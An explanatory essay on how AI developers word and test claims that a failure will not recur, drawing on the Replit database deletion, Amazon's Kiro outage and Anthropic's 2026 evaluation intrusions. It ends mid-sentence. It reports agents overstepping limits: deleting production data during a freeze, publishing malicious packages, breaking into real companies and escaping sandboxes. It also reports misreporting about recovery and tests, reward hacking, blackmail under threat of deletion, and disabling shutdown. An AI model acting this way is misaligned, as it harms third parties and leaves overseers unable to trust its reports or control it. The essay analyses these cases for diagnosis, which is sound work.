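# Developer claims that a fixed failure will not recur: how they are made and how they are tested

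## What a non-recurrence claim says and how to make it testable

A non-recurrence claim is a developer's statement that it has fixed a described kind of failure and that such failures will not happen again. Companies make these claims after crashes, outages and data losses, often within days, and customers and regulators must then decide how much to trust them. Many are hard to judge because they are worded too loosely for anyone to say what later event would prove them wrong. A claim made in July 2025 by Replit, an American software company, shows most of the difficulties.

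Replit runs a browser-based platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions such as editing files or running commands. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent 12 days building an application this way. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's production database, which holds live rather than test data. According to Fortune (2025), the loss included records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and happened during a code freeze, when Lemkin had forbidden all changes. The agent then wrote that recovery was impossible, which was wrong, and Lemkin restored the data himself. The stakes were modest. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the data were real but the application was a demonstration, and Lemkin lost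 around 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X on 20 July. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces much of his post, which said of the deletion, "Unacceptable and should never be possible." Masad wrote that Replit had started to roll out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", and was working on staging environments, which are copies of a live system for testing changes. Users could already restore a whole project from backup with one click. The agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, so Replit would force it to search that documentation. Replit would also add a planning-only mode, in which the agent could discuss a project without changing it. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and, according to NDTV, a postmortem to determine "exactly what happened".

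"Should never be possible" sets a standard, but it is not a forecast that Replit will meet that standard. The forecast is "prevent this categorically", and its meaning depends on what "this" refers to.

### Three strengths of claim

At its weakest, a non-recurrence claim says that a particular defect is gone. Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production at the time of the deletion, according to heise online, so a command run during development ran on live data. Anyone with an account could check the claim that this defect is gone by looking at which database a development session connects to, repeating the command that did the damage, and seeing whether the live data survive.

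A stronger reading is that Replit has closed the route to the harm, so that an agent working in the development environment cannot alter live data with that command or any other, even if it finds passwords. Repeating Lemkin's accident is not enough to establish this. Testers would have to list every path from the agent to the production database and try each one.

The strongest reading is that the agent's work will not cause customers to lose live data, even in ways nobody has yet thought of. This harm claim is the one customers care about.

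The relation between the three is one of sets. Let D be the data losses that arise from the shared database, R the losses in which the agent alters live data directly from development, and H all losses of live data through the agent's work. D lies inside R, and R inside H, so

P(H) = P(D) + P(R outside D) + P(H outside R).

Removing the shared database reduces the first term to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. Suppose ten customers a year had been losing data, six of them through the shared database. The other four would still lose data, and even a perfect test of the separation would not reveal those losses. Evidence for the harm claim therefore also supports the two weaker claims, but not vice versa.

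Replit's own documentation shows that the last term is not empty. According to Replit, the agent cannot modify the production database, but it can change the structure of the development database, and publishing the application applies those structural changes to the production database. If the agent renames a column and the user does not confirm the rename when publishing, the column's data is lost. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy of production, and waits for the user's approval. That seems a sensible design for a tool built to change software, but the agent's edit can still lead to lost customer data if the user approves it despite the warning.

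Readers often infer a stronger claim than the developer made. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* concluded from Masad's list that Replit would apparently never be able to go off the rails so badly again, and that a code freeze should now hold. Masad had promised a planning mode, which is different from an enforced freeze. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, was more careful. It counted five separate problems: the shared database, the agent's disregard of the freeze despite eleven warnings in capitals, its false statements about recovery, its lack of access to documentation, and the missing planning mode. SaaStr judged that separating the databases would have prevented the deletion entirely and that better documentation might prevent the false statements, but that a truly enforceable freeze remained out of reach on Replit and all comparable platforms. So there was good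 evidence of a fix for only one of the five problems, and the general reassurance was based on that one.

### Terms for the parts of a claim

A failure class is the set of events that a claim covers, defined by harm, mechanism and system. D, R and H above are three candidate classes for the same accident. A fix is any change to design, procedure, monitoring or training that is intended to prevent events in the claimed class. A recurrence is an event in that class that happens while the fix is in force. If an application's agent had deleted live data in August 2025, before the application received its separate database, the customer would have noticed little difference, but the event would not count as a recurrence under this definition.

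Exposure is how many times the failure could have happened, measured in units such as agent sessions, flights or miles driven. A month without the failure is weak evidence that it will not recur if agents ran only a few hundred sessions, and stronger evidence if they ran millions. How many sessions are enough is a statistical question.

Model training adjusts a model's internal numbers over a great many examples or practice tasks until its outputs score better. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, so a developer who trains a model to respect code freezes changes how often it does so, but cannot point to a line of code that now forbids the violation. Database separation, by contrast, is a barrier, which is a fix that blocks an action whatever the person or model tries to do.

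An evaluation, or "eval", is a test in which a developer gives a model set tasks and scores the results. The results are evidence of how the model behaves on those tasks and on sufficiently similar ones, though a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent scored on whether software passes its tests may rewrite the tests. Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with invented data and a false report on its tests. This looks similar to a user, but the complaint does not show what caused the behaviour. Reward hacking matters for non-recurrence claims because a developer who trains against a particular test may end up with a model that passes the test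 and still has the fault.

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, may not reflect everything that drives the model. Explanations a model gives afterwards deserve at least as much caution. Much of the press repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. The agent produced that statement in reply to Lemkin's questioning. It may or may not match the cause, so a fix should not be based on it.

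### Four forms of assurance

The public wording of an assurance takes one of four forms, and each commits its maker to something different.

A promise commits the developer to an intention. Masad called the safety of the Replit environment a "top priority". Replit could break that promise only if it stopped trying to make the environment safe, which outsiders would have trouble seeing.

A developer who lists measures commits only to putting them in place. Such a list is useful because outsiders can check whether the developer has delivered. Days after Masad's post, heise online reported that the database separation was in beta testing and due to reach all users within weeks. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* also described a beta feature that gave developers a separate development database by default. But the developer leaves readers to judge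 whether the measures are sufficient, so the failure can return after every measure is in place without the developer having stated anything false.

A developer who reports a test result vouches for an outcome under stated conditions. Replit, for example, might have reported that its agent tried a given number of times, by specified methods, to write to a production database from a development session, and that every attempt failed. Masad's post, as quoted in the press, includes no such result. Saying only that tests exist is a much weaker claim. In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup, on servers belonging to the hosting company Railway. "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this," Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Either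 the evaluations did not cover the path the agent took, or passing them did not predict what would happen on it, and his remark does not show which.

A guarantee rules the failure out, so a single counterexample refutes it. Replit also gave a guarantee. *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), an article from the news site The Cyber Express copied in the AI Incident Database, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". This is the most informative statement Replit made about the incident because it is the easiest to disprove.

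That sentence also needed the most qualification. The same spokesperson advised developers to enforce their own access controls on any third-party systems they connected, because Replit was securing only the environments it provided. "Any circumstance" therefore covered only Replit's own databases. Under Replit's older database system, however, copying an application also copied its database address, so both applications and their published versions used one database. Replit shut these shared databases down only on 8 June 2026, more than ten months after the deletion. On that description, an agent editing the development data of such an application would have been editing live data too, unless Replit had blocked it in some other way.

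Replit's guarantee did not name a remedy, as a commercial guarantee normally does. The refund to Lemkin was a gesture to one customer after the event. Under Replit's published division of responsibilities, customers are responsible for the code the agent generates and must lead the response to incidents that originate in their own application or data. If the guarantee failed, the visible consequence for Replit would be embarrassment, perhaps considerable.

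A claim's form (how firmly it is worded) and its strength (how much it covers) vary independently. A company can guarantee something narrow, such as that a setting is now off, or make a vague promise about something broad. Replit's guarantee was absolute in form, but its strength was that of a route claim.

### A template with six blanks

A claim becomes testable when its maker fills in six blanks:

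*In [system], [harm] through [mechanism] will not happen under [conditions of use] during [period]. The claim is wrong if [event].*

The table fills them in for Replit twice. The wording is illustrative. Replit published neither version.

| Blank | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| System | Applications with a separate production database supplied by Replit | Every application built with Replit's agent, including those that use outside databases |
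| Harm | Deletion or alteration of records in the production database | Any loss of live customer data, even a temporary one |
| Mechanism | A command that the agent issues from a development session | Anything the agent does or writes, including structural changes that take effect at publishing |
| Conditions of use | Default settings; the user has not given the agent the production password | Ordinary use, including users who misconfigure things or approve without reading |
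| Period | Twelve months from the day the application gets its separate database | As long as Replit offers the agent, across changes of model |
| Event that proves it wrong | One logged write to production that traces back to the agent's development session | One customer who loses live data after the agent's work, whether or not a backup restores it |

An engineer could test most of the narrow version in days, and it does not depend on how the model behaves, because the separation is a barrier. The period the claim covers is therefore less of a worry too. The Stack reported that Lemkin's agent ran on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A later model might follow instructions better or worse, but the database would stay locked. If Replit had instead trained the agent to obey freezes, the claim would need new evidence each time the model changed.

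The narrow version excludes most of what alarmed people. It does not cover ignored instructions, false statements about backups, outside databases, or data lost at publishing. It could also include so many conditions that no real accident would meet them all. One check is whether the original accident would have counted. Lemkin's would not count under the system blank because he had no separate database, and that exclusion is fair only because the fix is to supply one. If Replit had added a condition that users must not leave the agent working during a freeze, it would have excused the behaviour in dispute.

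The broad version covers what customers care about, but Replit could not honestly make it because too much depends on what customers connect, approve and misread. With a large number of users, the event in the last row would probably happen soon, and it would provide little evidence about whether the separation worked. A developer could still use the broad class to claim a lower rate, with fewer such losses per thousand applications than before, but would have to give up the word "never" and would need a count of losses from before the fix.

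An undated thread on Replit's user forum, *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, shows how much the narrow and broad versions of the claim differ. A user complains that the agent deleted a customer's database twice, the second time after being told never to do it again. Another user replies that the agent should no longer be able to touch a production database, and asks whether the first user has been running the live application on the development database. If so, the incident falls outside the narrow class of failures but inside the broad one. Nobody in the thread verifies the story, so it is weak evidence against Replit, but the second user is right to check which system the claim covers.

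Under the same template, the spokesperson's guarantee specifies the harm and implies the event that would refute it. Readers have to take the system and the conditions from the advice about third-party systems. The guarantee gives no period, which is a serious gap during a staged rollout because it could be true of one customer's application and false of another's.

### Which events belong together

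In December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to it. The parties disagreed from the start about which class of failure this was. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, Kiro settled on a plan to "delete and recreate the environment". Landymore, in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, adds from the same report that employees described an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI assistants. The tools worked with an operator's permissions, and in both cases the engineers had not required a second person's approval.

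In a reply published in February 2026, Amazon blamed the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon said that only one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, had failed, in one of 39 regions. It said it had added safeguards "to prevent this from happening again", including mandatory peer review for production access. It also said the report of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false.

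The number of events depends on how the blanks are filled. If the class is outages that follow an AI tool's unsupervised change, both events count, according to the employees. If it is outages made possible by a misconfigured role, the December event counts, but the earlier one does only if it had the same fault. If it is production changes that no second person approved, both count, but so do accidents that involved no AI. The count also depends on the harm blank. Landymore quotes an earlier Amazon statement that "in both instances" the cause was user error, which seems to conflict with the denial of a second event. The two statements are compatible if the earlier incident never reached an AWS service, which would make it an incident but not an AWS outage.

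Amazon's decision to class the failure as an access-control problem is defensible, because access controls stop careless engineers and badly behaved agents alike, and a fix at that level should outlast any particular tool. But the danger of a role with broad permissions is proportional to how often its holder chooses a destructive action, and an agent may choose to delete and rebuild a live environment more readily than an engineer would. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To support that, it would need to count the production changes made by agents and by people, and the failures in each group. Its published reply includes neither count.

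By leaving AI out of its description of the cause, Amazon also widened the class of failures its claim covers. If "this" in "prevent this from happening again" means outages from misconfigured roles, then the next such outage counts against the safeguards even if no AI tool was involved. If "this" means an agent deleting a live environment, the claim is narrower, but Amazon has to accept that the agent was part of the mechanism. Amazon cannot reasonably use the first meaning to explain the December outage and the second to judge the next one. The main safeguard is vague on the same point. The Stack observed that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for an agent.

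Within weeks, another incident tested this boundary. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes a second Amazon rebuttal, of 11 March, about a run of incidents on the company's retail site. Amazon acknowledged that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from outdated internal documentation, but held that the cause was unrelated to AI. Quinn, a persistent critic of the company, found this defence strange because the bad advice came from the tool and there were too few safeguards to stop one misled person from causing a broad failure. Because no agent acted, the incident falls outside a class of harmful agent actions, but it belongs to a class of outages to which AI tools contributed, and arguably to one of production changes made without an effective second check.

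Incident registers kept by outside organisations tend to sort incidents by whether AI was involved. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, records Amazon's explanation but still treats the tool's autonomous actions as central. The AI Incident Database lists AI as the main cause of the Replit deletion. Sorting this way is useful for counting accidents across an industry but less useful for judging a fix, because knowing that AI was involved does not identify what failed.

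Replit could have blamed user error, as Amazon did, and issued a reminder. Its spokesperson said that customers could already separate their databases by manual configuration and that Lemkin had not done so. SaaStr partly conceded the point, admitting that it had never imagined they were the same database. But Masad treated the failure as a fault of the platform, and the fix that followed protects even users who have never heard of the setting.

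In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent that competes with Replit's, deleted the database of the startup PocketOS while running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the startup's founder, Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because a single call to Railway's interface could wipe a storage volume, including the backups on it, without asking for confirmation. Both versions of Replit's claim cover only Replit's own agent, so the PocketOS deletion is not a recurrence under either version. A business deciding whether to give any coding agent access to its live data would still have good reason to count the Replit and PocketOS deletions together.

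## Finding the cause, and checking that it is the cause

People who blame the agent for the PocketOS and Amazon failures and people who blame the systems around it could both be right, because an accident usually requires several conditions at once. But which condition an investigator calls the cause largely determines what the developer fixes, and so what a non-recurrence claim can cover. Investigators choose the cause based partly on evidence and partly on a causal model, a general picture of how accidents happen.

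### Three causal models applied to one intrusion

The simplest causal model is a chain. An investigator asks why the failure happened, asks why again of each answer, and stops at a cause worth fixing, called the root cause. Taiichi Ohno, an engineer who shaped Toyota's production system, gave the example of a machine that had stopped because an overload blew a fuse. The overload came from a dry bearing, the bearing was dry because the oil pump was weak, the pump was weak because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scrap. An engineer who replaced only the fuse would soon have had to replace it again.

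James Reason, a British psychologist, compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator's slip, and others are latent conditions, such as a bad design that may go unnoticed for years. An investigator who uses this model lists the defences that failed or were missing and recommends repairing several of them, on the assumption that none will be perfect.

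Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, operators and software act as controllers that keep a process within limits, and each relies on feedback about the state of the process. An accident can happen even when no part breaks, if nobody set the right limit or a controller acts on an incorrect model of the process. The investigator therefore asks why the control system allowed the hazard, and recommends changes to responsibilities, limits and feedback.

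An incident from 2026 shows how much the three can differ. Anthropic was running its model Claude Mythos 5 through a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, Irregular, was connected. The model published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.

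Asking why outside systems ran the code quickly leads to the network. They ran it because the model published it on a real registry, which was possible because the environment had internet access. It had that access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The fix is then to close the connection and clear up the misunderstanding. But an investigator could also ask why the model chose to publish the package. Those answers lead to its reasoning and eventually to its training, and the fix is then to retrain it. The method has no rule for choosing between these two lines of questioning.

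Under Reason's model, the failure had several causes. Nobody had validated every path to the internet before the test, nobody monitored the run as it happened, reviews of transcripts and network logs were too thin, and the prompt set no limit on where the model could search. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The remedy is to add more layers, including the model's own judgement.

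On Leveson's account, the limit that mattered was that the AI model should act only on systems belonging to the exercise. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environment was sealed, and the prompt described it that way to the model. No feedback corrected this belief in time, since Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had ended. The remedy is to make someone responsible for checking the seal before each run, to report unexpected network traffic to a person who can stop it, and to give the model a way to stop too. An experiment based on another of the 2026 incidents supports the last measure. In that incident, a model looked elsewhere after its assigned target had shut down. Anthropic replayed the run with new instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing the target.

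Each of these accounts fits the facts, and an investigator who starts with only one of them is likely to choose the fix that follows from it. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight accident investigation manuals and called this pattern "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". All eight manuals were based on the assumption that accidents arise from chains of events with several contributing factors. The causes found in an investigation reflected the manual's assumptions, and then tended to become the list of things to repair. Because the study analysed manuals, it is better evidence of where investigators are told to look than of how closely experienced investigators follow the manuals.

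Something similar happens with AI incidents. After one of its models failed to follow instructions during long tasks, OpenAI trained it to remember instructions better. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, written by a verification engineer, instead points out that OpenAI's public report never mentioned the written requirement the model had broken, and treats the omission as a classic sign of a failed process. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers a partial remedy by having investigators consider three groups of factors every time: the system and its training, the context in which it ran, and its reasoning. This checklist widens the search, but investigators still need experiments to find out which factors mattered.

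### Four tests of a proposed cause

Engineers have a standard sequence for testing a suspected cause, which the Replit deletion can illustrate. First they reproduce the failure, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a change has stopped it. Here, they would run the agent's command on a copy of the system and check that the copy's live records disappear. Then they would remove only the suspected cause, by separating the databases, and run the command again. Finally, they would restore the shared database and repeat the command to see whether the failure returns. This last step is easy to skip, but without it they cannot rule out another reason the failure stopped, such as a software update that arrived the same day.

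Last, investigators look for cases where the suspected cause was present but the failure did not follow. Many Replit customers had shared databases and presumably lost nothing. The shared database therefore made the loss possible but did not cause it alone, and investigators still have to explain why the agent ran a destructive command.

A language model can behave differently each time it runs, so the tests compare rates. If the failure occurs at rate *p*₁ with the suspected cause present and *p*₀ with it removed, the share of failures that depends on the cause is

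(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misbehaviour, describes an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on models that blackmailed people when faced with deletion. One sentence in the prompt asked the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that sentence cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, so the sentence accounts for about 79% (68/86) of the blackmail in that setting. The rest must have another cause, and a developer who claimed the sentence was the cause would be wrong about one case in five.

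Motives are harder to test than prompts or databases because different motives can produce the same action. *Why did my model do that?* gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug in the software meant to monitor it. The agent may be scheming or merely confused, and the two call for very different fixes. The warning-shot essay collects ten alarming behaviours for which researchers found a more benign explanation. In one, models disabled a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation, but they stopped once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the task.

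The essay also describes how to test a motive by its predictions. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a check to a software library that already contained many errors, and in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. If it was avoiding work, it should bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised a third party to leave the errors alone, and it never did. The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding work, but found no sign that it tried to hide this. They added that it might have recognised the test. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, presents six such practice cases and a two-step protocol that begins with generating hypotheses.

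Stopping a behaviour does not always identify its cause. A firm enough instruction may stop a behaviour regardless of what caused it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. This matters for the experiments Anthropic ran on its own incidents.

### Anthropic's three diagnoses

The registry incident was one of three that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems after its target had shut down. All three took place in Irregular's environments, and in each the model was wrongly told in the prompt that there was no internet access.

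Anthropic first diagnosed the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that the models had been ordered to attack and given a false description of their surroundings, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. It conceded that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, but was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had recognised a real company and stopped.

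Without the open connection, these intrusions would not have happened, as Anthropic still held in September. But models could also have access without intruding, so access alone clearly did not determine what a model would do. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and had found intrusions in six. Many of those runs may have had no usable connection, so six in 141,006 is not the rate of intrusion given open access.

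On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a failure that did not have this cause. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. A misconfigured network therefore explains how the three July intrusions could come from supposedly sealed environments, but it cannot explain the wider class of unauthorised actions by a model that can reach outside systems. A claim that such actions will not recur needs to identify a cause in the model, or at least in the instructions it receives.

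By 31 August Anthropic had changed its diagnosis to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It listed what it did not yet know, including how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly ignored the signs.

The July post had stated flatly that the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It named two faults in the models: biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (persisting with a task even when this could cause harm). It regarded both as more severe forms of behaviour it had seen before. By then it had also found a fourth incident, which it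 had not yet examined as closely.

### What changed when the clues changed

The main new evidence came from resampling. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a saved transcript, change something it has just seen or written, and run it repeatedly to see whether it still takes the harmful action. In effect, they remove and restore one clue at a time. Anthropic's results differ sharply between the three models.

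| Model | What the researchers changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added signs that the systems were real | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; harmful actions stayed at about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0%; 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do it |
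| Research model, at the point where it had stopped | Nothing | It stopped again within ten actions in 5.5% of runs |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It never stopped |
| Research model | Inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real | It stopped every time |
| Research model | Inserted a statement that the internet was simulated | It never stopped |
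| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a business several years old | Actions against the target barely moved, from about 69% to 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | Actions fell to about 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | Actions fell to 0% |

For the research model, the July explanation holds up fairly well. Changing whether its reasoning described the systems as real changed the model from never stopping to always stopping. Inserting a neutral sentence raised the stopping rate to 14%, so the interruption may account for a little of the effect, but not most of it. The same experiment weakens Anthropic's reason for encouragement in July, which was the model's decision to stop. That decision was probably luck, since the model carried on in more than nine of ten replays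 from that moment.

Opus 4.7 had already written that it was dealing with a real website and real users, as the July post acknowledged, but it raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75% of samples, and when the researchers then asked who had granted it, it said every time that nobody had. Training this model to recognise the real internet would therefore not have fixed this failure.

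Mythos 5 is the hardest case. If a false belief had driven its actions, clues that weakened the belief should have reduced the harm, but they changed only what the model wrote, not what it did. The stated belief may have had little to do with the behaviour. Alternatively, the belief may have mattered, but the model treated anything short of certainty that it was false as permission to continue, which would fit the fact that it stopped when told outright. Both readings are worrying, because the first makes the model's written reasoning a poor guide to its actions and the second means that it accepted a large risk of harming real people.

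Anthropic's evidence of bias in Mythos 5 is somewhat weaker than it looks. Fresh copies of the model, seeing each piece of evidence alone, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model said so at only 1% of its steps during the incident. But the fresh copies were answering a direct question, and they had not read the developer's prompt saying that there was no internet access. That prompt gave the original model some reason to doubt evidence that looked real, so part of the gap may come from reasoning fairly from false information. The way the model handled its own doubts is harder to excuse. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or held back in 7%.

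Another experiment suggests a cause other than the model's beliefs. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped in 90% of replays. When three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%, and without any reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. The pattern suggests that a model partway through an attack continues mainly because it has already started. However, the fact that a recent reminder often stops the attack does not prove that the lack of one caused it.

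All these replays begin partway through a long transcript, which often already contains harmful acts, and another model simulates the responses of outside systems. Anthropic also used language models to grade most of the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, which seems right, and the conclusions above depend on such comparisons.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, added little. Anthropic used one tool that turns internal states into sentences and another that measures how closely they resemble the states that usually precede a given word. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of those (19%) the first tool produced text suggesting that the surroundings were real. The second tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in such passages, against 8.2% in a comparison set. Anthropic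 treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the first tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for an environment that really was simulated, which readers would need to judge the 19%. When the tool described a passage as "building a justification for continuing", it may only have been summarising the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

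### Looking for a cause in training

Resampling can show which clue a model responds to, but not why. The cause matters more for a claim about future models, and Anthropic did not definitively identify it.

Models such as Claude go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they practise tasks and receive rewards based on the results. Anthropic searched the RL records of several models for biased reasoning and found mild forms in a few per cent of episodes. For Mythos 5, the share fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training. In about 0.025% of its episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved as intended because of a defect. Since the rates did not rise, Anthropic concluded that RL was not obviously rewarding such reasoning.

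A steady or falling rate shows only that training did not make the behaviour more common during training. A small set of faulty tasks could still have taught the model an excuse that it uses mainly when it encounters both an impossible task and a real network. Anthropic itself suggests that models trained mostly in simulated environments may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This hypothesis is plausible, but the search did not test it.

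A more specific candidate is a decision about Mythos 5's training. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with environments that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and one without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it even though it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. In September, Anthropic called leaving the environments out a mistake. As a check, it continued training from a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, with a broader set of these environments. The average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

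This is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning in simulated tests, but weaker evidence about why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. The check used more environments than the first version had contained, so it does not measure the effect of removing the original ones. Unlike the first version, the second also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and a model that has learned not to ask may be less inclined to check whether it has permission. No published test separates the effects of the two changes.

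In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real RL environments that they knew to be open to reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to obtain an answer key, sometimes after describing the target as real. The checkpoint they started from never made an unauthorised attack. In one simplified simulation, the reward-hacking variant attacked an outside company in 38% of runs.

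This satisfies the first test, and in part the second and third, since the same model behaves badly only after the cheating. Extensive reward hacking can produce a model that attacks third parties, but there are reasons to doubt that it caused the real incidents. In that same simplified simulation, Mythos 5 never attacked, although it had been responsible for the worst of the real incidents. The experimental model also wrote about satisfying the grader, whereas Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that nothing around it was real. And the researchers had deliberately chosen 80 flawed environments, while most of Anthropic's production environments are sound. In a review that spring, the company flagged just over a tenth of its environments, for all kinds of defects.

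Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a "plausible risk factor" behind the recent incidents, which the experiment supports. The personal takeaways that accompany their post make a stronger claim, calling it a "pretty plausible culprit". The experiment is evidence that reward hacking raises the chance of such incidents, not that it caused these particular ones. Some support for the general effect comes from outside the company. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom looked for it at AISI without Anthropic's production environments and found it to a limited extent.

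Connecting reward hacking to the real incidents would require retraining a model like Mythos 5 without the flawed environments and comparing the two models, which would be expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has asked for this kind of removal experiment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents itself. Its 5 November report on Anthropic is separate and covers AI-assisted research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out, so the September diagnosis still rests on Anthropic's own analysis.

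A developer who does not know why a failure became rarer also cannot be sure of keeping it rare in the next model. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that later Claude models abuse what they find outside a sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did, but that Anthropic's researchers struggle to explain the drop.

### Wording a provisional cause

There is a strong case that Anthropic was right to say something before September. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Because of that disclosure, Anthropic started searching its own records two days later and identified its three incidents within a day. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. If OpenAI had waited for a full account of the causes, Anthropic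 would probably have discovered its own incidents later. METR accepts that a full investigation can take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can supply basic facts sooner.

Early disclosure means publishing before the diagnosis is finished. A company could report the facts and leave out the cause, but in practice it has to act on some working diagnosis, and outsiders can only criticise that choice if they know what the diagnosis is.

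Readers still have reason to expect that a first diagnosis may err in the developer's favour. An operational failure in a partner's environment is easier for an AI developer to accept than a fault in its models, and both of Anthropic's revisions moved towards a fault in the models. That is not evidence of bad faith, particularly as Anthropic published the revisions itself.

Anthropic's July post was cautious in some places and not in others. It said that it reflected current understanding, that the line between operational and alignment failures was not sharp, and that three incidents were too few for comparing models. The statements about what Claude believed carried no such caution, although the main diagnosis depended on them and the only evidence for them was the models' own writing. A provisional cause needs its hedge at the inference that holds up the rest. An illustrative version for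 July might have read:

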